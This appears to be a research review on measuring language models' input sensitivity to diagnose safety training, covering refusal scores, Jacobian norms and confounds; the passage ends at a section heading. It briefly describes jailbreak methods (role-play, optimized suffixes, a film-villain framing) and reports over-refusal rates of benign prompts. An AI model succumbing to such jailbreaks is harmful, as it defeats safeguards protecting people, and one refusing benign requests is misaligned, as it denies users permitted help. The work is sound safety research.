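# Input Sensitivity of Language Models as a Diagnostic for Learned Safety Behavior

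## What is input sensitivity, and why might safety training change it?

Input sensitivity is how much a language model's output changes when its input changes slightly. The measure comes from work on image classifiers, where researchers studied how much a network's output changes when a picture is slightly altered. Researchers can also use it to study a chatbot's safety training, the stage of development in which the model learns to refuse harmful requests. Developers usually check the result of that training by sending the model prompts and grading its responses. Input sensitivity instead indicates how close the model was to responding differently, and how small a change to the prompt would have been enough to make it do so.

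This would be useful in practice because good results on a fixed set of test prompts are weak evidence about prompts nobody tried. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers with ten attempts could get past a model's safeguards about half the time.

### From text to probabilities

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way to build the vocabulary of tokens. The procedure starts with single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats. In the string "abcababc", the first merge is "ab". On a large body of text, this produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words have their own token.

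The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a long vector of numbers learned in training. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and the last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025). *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a five-token prompt after which "Berlin" should get the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one and "Paris" an even lower one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so we can calculate or estimate the probability that the model refuses a given prompt.

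The derivative is the natural way to measure how fast that number changes as the prompt changes. It is the change in output divided by the change in input, as the change in input shrinks towards zero. We can't take a derivative with respect to words, because there is no half step from "kill" to "stop". Baptista and colleagues describe the space of tokens as having "no notion of continuity". But we can take one with respect to embeddings, because an embedding can move by a thousandth in any coordinate and the operations after the lookup have derivatives. *PerturbScore* (2023) notes that noise can be added directly to the pixels of an image, but in language it can be added only to the embeddings.

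A drawback of using embeddings is that nearly all points in the embedding space correspond to no word. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) shifted the embeddings of a text by a consistent, measurable amount and then mapped each shifted vector back to the nearest token. This recovered the original tokens in every task, so no one could have produced the change by typing different text. Distance in the space is also an imperfect guide to meaning, because training doesn't guarantee that synonyms lie close together.

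*The King is Naked* (2021) states that if a model's decision holds under every embedding change up to a given size, it also holds under every word swap within that size. The reverse is not true, because a model can withstand all those swaps and still fail at an embedding within the same range that matches no word.

### Safety training, refusals and jailbreaks

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but hasn't been specifically trained to follow or decline instructions. Further training stages turn it into a tuned model.

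The first of these is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to example prompts. For safety, some of the examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal to help. Not many of these pairs are needed. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models then refused over 90% of harmful test prompts, but the tuned models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, which researchers call over-refusal.

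Preference training usually comes next. The model learns from comparisons or ratings instead of a single correct response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate outputs and training pushes the model towards what they rate highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. For a harmful prompt, the better response is the refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using refusals written by the model itself, because human-written refusals were so unlike its own style that training on them inflated the refusal rate. For a benign prompt, the better response is a helpful answer rather than an unnecessary refusal, as in the pairs described in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026).

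Supervised tuning and preference training seem to do different jobs. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, a model with only supervised tuning wrongly refused 40.5% of benign prompts. Adding preference training (DPO) cut that to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. In the study's interpretation, supervised tuning teaches the model how to refuse and preference training teaches it when. If that holds more widely, the line between answering and refusing should sharpen during preference training.

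A jailbreak is an attempt to get around a model's safety training. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) lists the common methods, including role-play, distracting context, and having a second model write the prompt. Some attacks use an optimizer to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to the end of a request. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they build such attacks themselves and train the model to refuse them.

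Studies of sensitivity sort prompts into four input classes. The first three examples below come from Lu and colleagues.

- Benign prompts are harmless and look it: "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms."
- Borderline prompts are harmless but look harmful on the surface: "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?"
- Harmful prompts ask for something the model should not provide: "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?"
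- Jailbreak prompts are harmful requests altered so that a safety-trained model answers them. An example would be the question about terminating people, wrapped in a request to play a film villain who never declines a question.

A prompt is a jailbreak prompt only if it succeeds, so whether it counts as one depends on the model. If one model answers an altered request and another refuses it, the request is a jailbreak prompt only for the first model.

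Borderline prompts matter most for locating a boundary, because they can differ from harmful ones by only a word or two. *XSTest* (2023), a widely used test set, contains 250 borderline prompts and 200 clearly unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Single words can strongly affect whether a model refuses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) cites "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are alarming in some settings but routine in database code.

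### Four quantities

Write x for the embeddings of a prompt, laid end to end as one long vector, and f(x) for the model's outputs.

**The Jacobian** is the table of all the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs:

Jᵢⱼ(x) = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ

Entry (i, j) of the Jacobian J(x) is the rate at which output i changes as input coordinate j changes. For a small step δ in the input, the output changes by roughly J(x)δ. A common single-number summary of the Jacobian is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, show that this norm measures average sensitivity, because if random noise of variance ε is added to every input coordinate, the expected squared change in the output is about ε times the squared norm.

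**The gradient norm** applies when only one output is of interest, such as the probability p(x) of refusal. The Jacobian then has a single row, the gradient ∇p, and its length is

‖∇p(x)‖ = √( Σⱼ (∂p/∂xⱼ)² )

This is the rate of change in the steepest direction from x. The rate is lower in other directions and may be close to zero in many of them.

**The local Lipschitz constant** covers a neighbourhood instead of a point. For all inputs within distance r of x,

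Lᵣ(x) = the largest value of |p(u) − p(v)| / ‖u − v‖, over all pairs u ≠ v in the neighbourhood

The local Lipschitz constant is the largest average rate of change between any two points near a given input. Luo (2025) states in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* that, for a differentiable function on a region without holes or dents, such as a ball, this constant equals the largest gradient norm in the region. The constant must be local because attention, the operation by which a transformer mixes information between tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

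**The margin** is how far the score lies from the threshold τ at which the decision flips:

m(x) = |p(x) − τ|

If the model refuses whenever refusal is more likely than not, τ is one half, and a prompt with a 90% probability of refusal has a margin of 0.4. The input has to move at least the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant before the decision can change, as long as that distance stays inside the neighbourhood.

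The slope at a point and the largest slope around it are easy to confuse, but they can differ enormously. In a made-up model where refusal depends on a single coordinate s, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−8s)), the decision flips at s = 0. At s = 1 the model refuses with a probability of 99.97%, and the slope is about 0.0027. Dividing the margin, p − 0.5, by that slope suggests that the input could move 186 units before the decision flipped, but it flips after one unit. The slope at the boundary is 2, about 750 times the slope at s = 1, and a measurement taken only at s = 1 would miss this. Dividing the margin by the largest slope within one unit gives 0.25, which is a correct but overcautious lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

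### The diagnostic idea

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended policy of safety training as a step function that equals 1 for every prompt the model should refuse and 0 for every other prompt. The model learns a probability of refusal between 0 and 1, which is smoother than the step and can rise above 0 for harmless prompts.

Input sensitivity could therefore serve as a diagnostic for learned safety behavior. If safety training teaches a model to decide between answering and refusing, the probability of refusal should barely change among prompts the model clearly answers or clearly refuses, and change sharply near the boundary between them. Different classes of prompts lie in different places relative to that boundary, so the model's sensitivity should differ between classes. A base model should lack this pattern because it has not learned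 the decision.

| Input class | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | rarely refuses, flat | rarely refuses, flat |
| Harmful | rarely refuses, flat | nearly always refuses, flat |
| Borderline | rarely refuses, flat | could go either way, steep |
| Jailbreak | rarely refuses, flat | answers, but steep if the attack stopped just past the boundary |

Image classifiers give some support by analogy. Novak and colleagues moved an input along a path through three training images of handwritten digits. The Jacobian norm dropped near each image and rose in between, more so when the digits belonged to different classes. Their networks were small by today's standards and had a different architecture, and the researchers warned against applying the result to other tasks without care.

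The pattern, if it appears, may not mean what it seems to mean. One reason is that the slope in the made-up model above equals 8 × p × (1 − p), which is tiny whenever p is near 0 or 1, whatever the model has learned. A low slope may therefore reflect only confidence, and a model can be confident and wrong. Novak and colleagues found misclassified images whose Jacobian norm was many orders of magnitude smaller than that of correctly classified ones. Similarly, if a model were nearly certain to answer a jailbreak prompt, the slope would be as low as for a question about hurricanes. A fair comparison between classes has to allow for this, for instance by matching prompts on refusal probability or by measuring the scores before they are converted to probabilities.

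It is also unclear how much of the structure comes from safety training. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that pretrained models can already recognize harmfulness, and that safety training ties this recognition to refusal. If so, a base model's inner layers could be sensitive to harmful content even though its refusal probability barely changes. The result of comparing base and tuned models would then depend on which output one differentiates.

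The assumption that a model either complies or refuses is also getting weaker. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models towards a refusal boundary based on the user's apparent intent, which made their behavior brittle. Its o3 model fully answered one technical question about setting off fireworks material but flatly refused another that asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. For GPT-5, the company switched to a reward that multiplies the helpfulness of a response by its safety, so that the model can give general guidance and leave out the dangerous detail. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research towards responses of this sort. Plainly malicious requests still get a refusal. But for requests with both good and bad uses, it may be better to differentiate the amount of harmful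 detail in the response than the probability of refusal.

Even so, sensitivity could add something to graded responses. A grade records how a response was classified, but not how close it was to being classified differently. While tuning one of their models, Lu and colleagues tracked the probability of refusal for the hurricane prompt. It rose to about 10% in the early and middle part of training, even though the model's general response quality held up. They interpret such a rise as fragility, meaning that the model does not refuse yet, but a small perturbation makes it more likely to. Grades also depend on the grader. Chen points out that keyword matching misses a harmful answer that opens with an apology, and a language model acting as judge has its own biases. Sensitivity only partly avoids this problem, since many versions measure the slope of a score from the same kind of judge.

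Grading responses on both sides of the boundary takes less computation than measuring sensitivity and requires no derivatives. López-Ávila and colleagues built pairs of political prompts on the same subject, one asking for manipulation and one harmless. Adding such pairs to the training data cut wrongful refusals of the harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. An ordinary test set of harmful prompts would have shown the small loss but not the large gain. Measuring sensitivity is useful only if it reveals something that well-chosen pairs do not, such as which part of the network produces the switch between answering and refusing, or how the model behaves in directions for which nobody has written a pair.

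Whether input sensitivity can serve as a diagnostic for learned safety behavior depends on three questions. The first is whether sensitivity shows where safety training acts, both across classes of prompt and inside the network. The second is whether it predicts which prompts and models an attacker can jailbreak. The third is whether low sensitivity throughout a neighborhood of a prompt can support a guarantee that no small change to the prompt will turn a refusal into an answer.

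## How is a language model's sensitivity to its input measured?

To measure sensitivity, a researcher must choose which output to watch, which form of the input to change, and how to turn the size of a change into one number. Chen divides the methods into those that change the input and compare the results, and those that calculate a gradient. Both require all three choices, and different choices can lead to different rankings of the same prompts.

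### Choosing an output

The broadest option is to measure the change in the full list of logits. This requires no decision about what counts as a refusal, but nearly all the logits are for words that have nothing to do with refusing. Some of the change may also have no effect on the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves them the same. Subtracting the average logit from each logit before measuring removes this part of the change.

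For refusal itself, the usual shortcut is the first token of the response. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) lists the tokens most likely to open a given model's refusals, adds up their probabilities at the end of the prompt, and converts the total P into log-odds:

refusal score = log( P / (1 − P) )

The score is zero when refusal tokens hold half the probability. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, use a logit gap instead. It compares a set R of refusal tokens with a set C of tokens that signal compliance, where z is a token's logit:

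gap = log Σ exp(z) over R − log Σ exp(z) over C

With one token in each set, this is the refusal token's logit minus the answer token's logit. The two scores can disagree. If a perturbation makes the model more likely to open with a token from neither set, the log-odds of refusal fall, but the gap can stay the same.

Both scores are reliable only if the tokens are well chosen. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses "I" for Llama-3.1-8B, and "I" or "As" for Qwen3-8B, which often starts its refusals with "As a language model". The paper checks this choice on the models' responses to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where the tokens opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant answers.

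A longer phrase is not always a better measure of refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" as its refusal score for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. About 88% of the model's refusals began with that phrase, but given one refused and one answered prompt, the refused one had the higher score only about 76% of the time. So even an exact derivative of this score would be a rough measure of how sensitive refusal is to the input.

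A third option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole next-token distribution has moved, including changes unrelated to refusal. Its gradient at the original prompt can't be used to measure sensitivity, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and so the gradient is also zero. For small steps, the divergence grows with the square of the step size, so researchers have to report the step size with it.

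The position of the measurement also matters. Weng and colleagues measure sensitivity just before the first visible token of the answer. In a model that reasons before answering, this point comes after the reasoning. A gradient taken there with respect to the prompt holds the reasoning text fixed, so it leaves out how changing the prompt would change the reasoning.

### Choosing an input

Most gradient methods use the embeddings of the whole prompt, but they can also treat each token separately. Chen describes a method that calculates the gradient of the log-probability of "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." with respect to each token's embedding, then takes the norm of each gradient. The tokens with the largest norms have the most influence on whether the model complies.

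Researchers can also take derivatives with respect to a hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to the next. This measures only the effect of the layers after that point. The Jacobian lens averages such derivatives to translate a hidden state into the words it pushes the model towards.

Sensitivity can also be measured by editing the text itself, which avoids the problem that most embedding vectors don't correspond to any word. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines local sensitivity as the largest divergence between output distributions that a single edit can cause, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character or token. Finding the true maximum requires trying every edit, which means testing about 38,000 strings for single-character edits to a 200-character prompt with an alphabet of 95 characters.

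Sampling some of the edits takes less computation than testing them all, but it gives an average. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the average divergence over a set of changes can't exceed the worst case, and equals it only if the sampling concentrates on the worst change. An attacker looks for the worst case, so an average can make a model seem safer than it is. The paper counts only changes that preserve the meaning of the prompt. This matters for refusal because a single edit can make a harmful request harmless, and the model should then respond differently.

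For changes of wording, Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, connect text to gradients. They run two prompts with the same meaning through the model, measure the distance between their hidden states at a given layer, and multiply it by the gradient norm:

change in log-probability ≤ gradient norm × distance between hidden states

In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient norm was higher in the early layers than in the later ones, while the distance grew from nearly 0 to about 70. The inequality ignores higher-order terms, which may not be small at a distance of 70, so it is not a strict limit. The product still works as an index because it correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

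### Choosing a norm

In a made-up model with two inputs and two outputs, each output depends only on the matching input. The first output changes three times as fast as its input, and the second changes at the same rate as its input, so the Jacobian has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

- The Frobenius norm is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16.
- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any small step. Here it is 3, for a step along the first input.
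- The directional sensitivity along the second input is 1.

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) divides the squared Frobenius norm by the number of input dimensions, which gives the average squared stretch of a step in a random direction. In the example, this average is 5, so a typical random step grows by a factor of about 2.2, not far below the worst case of 3.

The difference between the typical and worst case is much larger in a language model. A prompt of 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token has 409,600 input coordinates, and the square root of 409,600 is 640. A random step therefore changes a score by about 1/640 as much as a step of the same length in the steepest direction.

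*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) combines the two norms into an effective rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. A value of 1 means the output responds to only one input direction, and higher values mean the response is spread over more directions. In the example, the effective rank is about 1.1.

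Measuring sensitivity also requires a norm for the size of the perturbation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines Lipschitz constants for any pair of input and output norms, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose a gradient has length 1, spread evenly over the 409,600 coordinates. A perturbation of size 0.01 can change the score by at most 0.01 if size means the total length of the step, but by as much as 6.4 if it means the most that any one coordinate may move.

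### Estimating gradients and norms

Backpropagation gives the exact gradient of a single score, such as the logit gap. The computer runs the prompt through the model and stores the intermediate values. It then works backwards from the score to the embeddings, multiplying by each layer's derivatives. One backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every input coordinate.

A full Jacobian is much harder to handle. For the 100-token prompt, the matrix that relates one layer's hidden states to the next layer's is 409,600 by 409,600 and takes up about 670 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) gets exact matrices by feeding each layer a single token, which reduces the size to 4,096 by 4,096. But this removes the influence of tokens on one another, which is how a jailbreak suffix would affect the request before it.

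Estimators avoid writing down the matrix J at all. They rely on two operations that standard software provides. A Jacobian-vector product takes an input direction v and returns Jv, the resulting change in the output. A vector-Jacobian product goes the other way, from an output direction back to the input. **Power iteration** alternates between the two to find the spectral norm:

1. Pick a random input direction v of length 1.
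2. Calculate Jv. Its length is the current estimate.
3. Carry Jv back to the input with a vector-Jacobian product.
4. Rescale the result to length 1 and return to step 2.

Each round turns v closer to the direction that J stretches most. In the two-input example, starting halfway between the inputs gives successive estimates of 2.24, 2.98 and 3.00. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early understates the sensitivity. Jaca and colleagues use 50 rounds to measure how a model's attention layers amplify perturbations.

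**Random projections** estimate the Frobenius norm. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, draw a random direction v of length 1 in the space of the C outputs, use it to combine the outputs into one score, and backpropagate that score. The squared length of the gradient, multiplied by C, is correct on average:

‖J‖² = C × average of ‖vJ‖²

In the example, a single draw can give anything from 2 to 18, and the average is 10. Hoffman and colleagues found that one projection per image was enough for training image classifiers, because the errors partly cancel over a batch of 100 images. Errors don't cancel this way when only one prompt is being diagnosed. If nearly all the change lies along one output direction, the estimate of the squared norm has a relative error of about √(2/n) with n projections, which is 14% with 100 projections.

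Random noise can replace gradients in measuring sensitivity. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds noise to the embeddings several times and records the variance of a token's log-probability. For small noise, the formula from Novak and colleagues converts this variance to the squared gradient norm.

The local Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest point in a neighbourhood of the input, so measuring it requires a search. Luo and colleagues describe using an optimizer to move the input toward the point where the gradient norm is largest. The search can miss that point, so it may underestimate the constant and can't prove that a model is safe.

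If researchers can only sample text from the model, they have to estimate its sensitivity by **finite differences**. They sample responses to the original prompt and to a slightly changed one, count the refusals in each set, and divide the difference in counts by the size of the change. Chen describes a jailbreak detector that estimates the gradient of the refusal loss from such comparisons. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) swaps a token for its nearest neighbour in embedding space and compares distributions of responses, because two responses to the same prompt can differ by chance.

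Sampling noise seriously limits this measurement. With 100 responses at each of two points and a refusal rate near 50%, the difference in refusal rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Dividing by a step of 0.1 gives the slope a standard error of about 0.7. If the steepest slope were 10, the slope in a random direction among the 409,600 coordinates would be about 0.016, which is too small to detect with that much noise. A larger step reduces the error but averages the slope over a longer distance.

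The compute figures below are for the same 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass.

| Quantity | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm of one score | Backpropagation | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Slope in one direction | Jacobian-vector product | about 2 forward passes |
| Frobenius norm of all logits, exact | One backward pass per logit | 100,000 backward passes |
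| Frobenius norm of all logits, estimated | Random projections | 1 backward pass per projection |
| Spectral norm | Power iteration | 2 derivative passes per round, so 100 for 50 rounds |
| Local Lipschitz constant | Search for the steepest point | several passes per search step, often hundreds of steps |
| Slope of the refusal rate in one direction | Finite differences on sampled text | 200 full responses |

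### Rotating hidden states

Perturbing a hidden state also complicates measurement because adding a vector usually changes both the state's direction and its length, which models treat differently. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the typical size of its entries before each attention or feed-forward block. Jaca and colleagues derive the Jacobian of RMSNorm, which removes any part of the perturbation that points along the state and divides the rest by the state's size. A perturbation of a given length therefore has half the effect on the next block if the state is twice as long.

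Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, deal with this by rotating the state instead. To turn a state a by an angle α towards a direction d, they take the part of d at right angles to a, written d⊥, and calculate

a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖

The perturbation is called norm-matched because the state keeps the same length at every angle. It is applied at an early layer, and the response is how far the state moves at the second-to-last layer. The response typically stays small up to a certain angle and then rises, a pattern known as an activation plateau. Sensitivity is measured by the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest angle at which the response passes a threshold. Finding it takes one forward pass per angle, direction and prompt.

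The angle at which the response reaches a threshold shows where a plateau ends. A gradient taken in the middle of the plateau would be small and would not show this. But the angle depends on the threshold. The researchers first tried a single threshold for all directions and abandoned it. With KL divergence as the response, sensitivity varied between directions by a factor of up to about 70, so some directions never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost at once.

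The method also needs directions to compare. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim average the differences in hidden states between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", to get meaningful directions. A study of refusal could use pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Their strictest control averages the differences between randomly paired prompts. These directions have the same statistical spread as real differences between hidden states but no shared concept, so a stronger response to the meaningful direction is less likely to be explained by general variation in hidden states.

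### How far does a local measurement reach?

A gradient is exact only for infinitely small steps. Jaca and colleagues tested how well it describes larger ones by perturbing a token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and tracking the effect through the layers. In the middle of the network, the effect grew in proportion to the initial perturbation, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 (a perfectly linear response would give 1). The proportionality broke down for very small perturbations because 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so rounding hid smaller changes. Researchers can guard against both nonlinearity and rounding error by calculating in 32-bit precision and repeating the measurement with several step sizes.

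In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) freezes the attention weights, the divisor in the normalization layers and the gates in the activation functions, which are the parts of the calculation that make a model nonlinear. He then computes a "detached" Jacobian. Multiplying this Jacobian by the input embeddings reproduces the model's output embedding with a relative error of about one in a million. He showed this for several model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

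The detached Jacobian, however, does not measure sensitivity. For example, if f(x) = x · x and the second factor is frozen at x = 3, the function becomes 3x. This gives the correct output of 9 at x = 3, but its slope is 3, while the true slope is 6. Freezing removes the part of the response that comes from the second factor changing. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian holds only at the input where he computed it, not at nearby inputs. It can show how a model arrived at a refusal, but finding out what a small change to the input would do requires the ordinary Jacobian.

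### Probabilities, logits and distances

The one-coordinate model of refusal used earlier had a steepness of 8. For a general steepness k, the refusal probability p has slope k × p × (1 − p), and the log-odds of refusal are ks, where s is the distance from the boundary. Two such models compare as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness k | 4 | 8 |
| Refusal probability | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
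| Gradient norm of the probability | 0.004 | 0.000008 |
| Gradient norm of the log-odds | 4 | 8 |
| Margin in log-odds | 6.91 | 13.82 |
| Distance to the boundary | 1.73 | 1.73 |

An attacker has to move the input equally far for model A and model B, but model A appears 500 times as sensitive as model B when measured by probability gradients and half as sensitive when measured by log-odds gradients. Only the margin in log-odds divided by the log-odds gradient gives the correct comparison, so a study should report the margin and the gradient, along with the probability. In a real model, the log-odds don't follow a straight line, so the ratio is a first estimate that researchers need to check by moving the input.

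The 500-fold difference comes from softmax saturation, the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1. *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of stability, the Token Constraint Bound, that shows the same effect. The bound is a fixed tolerance divided by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the next-token probabilities with respect to the final hidden state, so a larger bound means a more stable prediction. It goes to infinity as one token's probability approaches 1.

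On one school maths problem, the bound for Llama-3.1-8B was 8.2 with a prompt that led it to the correct answer, and about 49,000 with a prompt that led it to a wrong answer with near-total certainty. Liu and colleagues describe the second state as confidently and stably wrong. But a bound that large mostly reflects the saturated probability, and it is hard to tell how much information it adds to the probability. An older comparison on image classifiers also favours logits. In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), training a network to have a small Jacobian worked somewhat better with logits than with probabilities.

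Matching prompts on refusal probability, as well as reporting logit gradients and margins, controls for saturation when comparing classes of prompt.

### Other confounds in comparing prompts and models

**Prompt length** is the most obvious problem when measuring sensitivity to jailbreaks, which are often much longer than the requests they contain. Jaca and colleagues found that the spectral norm of attention over a whole prompt grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. A prompt four times as long would have about twice the norm, even if the extra text were harmless.

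The position of a change matters too. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models a string of 190 zeros and altered versions of it, and compared the next token. Changes near the start had almost no effect, and changes in the middle had less effect than later ones. Researchers can control for this by comparing prompts with the same number of tokens, padding the shorter ones with neutral text if necessary, and making the changes at the same distance from the end.

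**Embedding scale** affects the gradient norm, and therefore comparisons between models. Suppose two models are otherwise identical, but one has embeddings twice as long and a first layer that halves them. Both models give the same outputs, but the one with longer embeddings has half the gradient norm. Multiplying the gradient norm by the typical embedding length corrects for this by measuring the perturbation relative to the size of the input.

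*Breach in the Shield* (2025) defines its stability measure with a metric on the space of perturbations, so changing units doesn't alter the result. Input scale may still matter for other reasons, though. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) derives, for a simplified form of attention, that inputs with larger norms tolerate only smaller perturbations. Researchers should therefore also report input norms.

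**Normalization layers** make the effect of a perturbation depend on the length of the hidden state, which differs between layers, tokens and models. Researchers can control for this with norm-matched rotation when they perturb the state directly, or by multiplying the gradient norm by the length of the state when they use gradients.

**Chat templates** complicate the comparison between base and tuned models. A template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Tuned models are trained to use it, while base models usually have had little or no training on it. Weng and colleagues used the template for their tuned models and measured the base models at the last token of the input, so differences between the base and tuned models could come from the template instead of the tuning.

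They therefore repeated the comparison for six pairs of models, using the same input and position for both models in each pair. The tuned models still showed a stronger push towards refusal in all six pairs, but the layers where it appeared varied. Training is a safer explanation for the stronger push than for the layers where it appeared. Templates also have large effects in ordinary tasks. Liu and Chu found that the wording around a question typically influenced the logits more than the question did. The control is to run both models with and without the template and report both results.

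Models with different vocabularies can divide the same refusal phrase into different numbers of tokens, which affects the phrase's probability. If every token has a probability of 50%, a two-token phrase has a probability of 25% and a four-token phrase about 6%. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each phrase's log-probability by its number of tokens and using the phrase with the highest result.

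Sensitivity also depends on how the output tokens' embeddings are arranged. Liu and colleagues moved the embeddings of competing tokens closer together or further apart while keeping every probability fixed, and their bound changed as predicted for 90% of prompts. Weng and colleagues control for this by repeating each measurement with 16 other sets of tokens, matched to the refusal set, and dividing the refusal result by the median of the others. A ratio near 1 means that the model responds no more strongly in its refusal words than in other words, so a high sensitivity would be little evidence about refusal.

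## Does safety training change sensitivity differently for safe and unsafe prompts?

The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 experiment on a very small model that learned an artificial language. Safety training made the model's output less sensitive to changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to changes in safe ones. Language models are already insensitive to small changes in many places before refusal training, so this result is easy to over-interpret.

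### Flat regions before safety training

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied this insensitivity in the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They took two prompts that differed only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". After the first layer, they replaced the last token's vector with a mixture of the two prompts' vectors, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final vector had moved. They repeated this for 50 mixtures, going gradually from one prompt to the other. The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. They call the stretches where it barely changed stable regions. When the two prompts had similar meanings, such as a cloud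 of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output of Qwen2-0.5B changed at a nearly constant rate, which suggests that both prompts lay in the same region.

Stable regions form during pretraining. Janiak and colleagues repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using checkpoints from throughout the training of the OLMo models. At random initialization, the output changed almost linearly. The jump became steeper as the model processed more text, and was steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

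In *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the flat stretches to the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) in GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with no refusal training. Each layer of the model has an attention block and an MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. When they held the MLP outputs fixed along the path, the flat stretches disappeared. Holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The norm of the MLPs' Jacobians also spiked where the output jumped.

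The width of a plateau depends on the direction of the perturbation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated hidden states towards mixtures of two meaningful directions, such as gender and wealth. They modeled the effect by raising the size of the perturbation along each direction to a power p and adding the results. If p is 2, only the total length of the perturbation matters. They found that p was typically 2.3 for meaningful directions and 2.0 for random ones. At 2.3, if the two directions have equal effects, an equal mixture has to be about 5% larger than a perturbation along one of them to break the plateau. They interpret this as error correction, in which the layers remove small disturbances that don't match a meaningful feature, but acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect a more general robustness that models learn in training.

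Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a similar structure in Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3. Hidden states from real text sit in regions called basins. Later layers compress the space within each basin and stretch the space between basins. Llama had separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek text. Llama 3 8B Instruct also had one basin for refusals and another for compliance. Moving the hidden state of just the first response token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

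The refusal example covers only a few prompts and has no base model for comparison. The language basins suggest that models form flat regions for many distinctions unrelated to safety, so a flat response around a harmful prompt is not by itself evidence of safety training. Better evidence would come from comparing the model just before and just after safety training and finding that flatness changed differently for harmful prompts than for benign ones.

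### A controlled test in an artificial language

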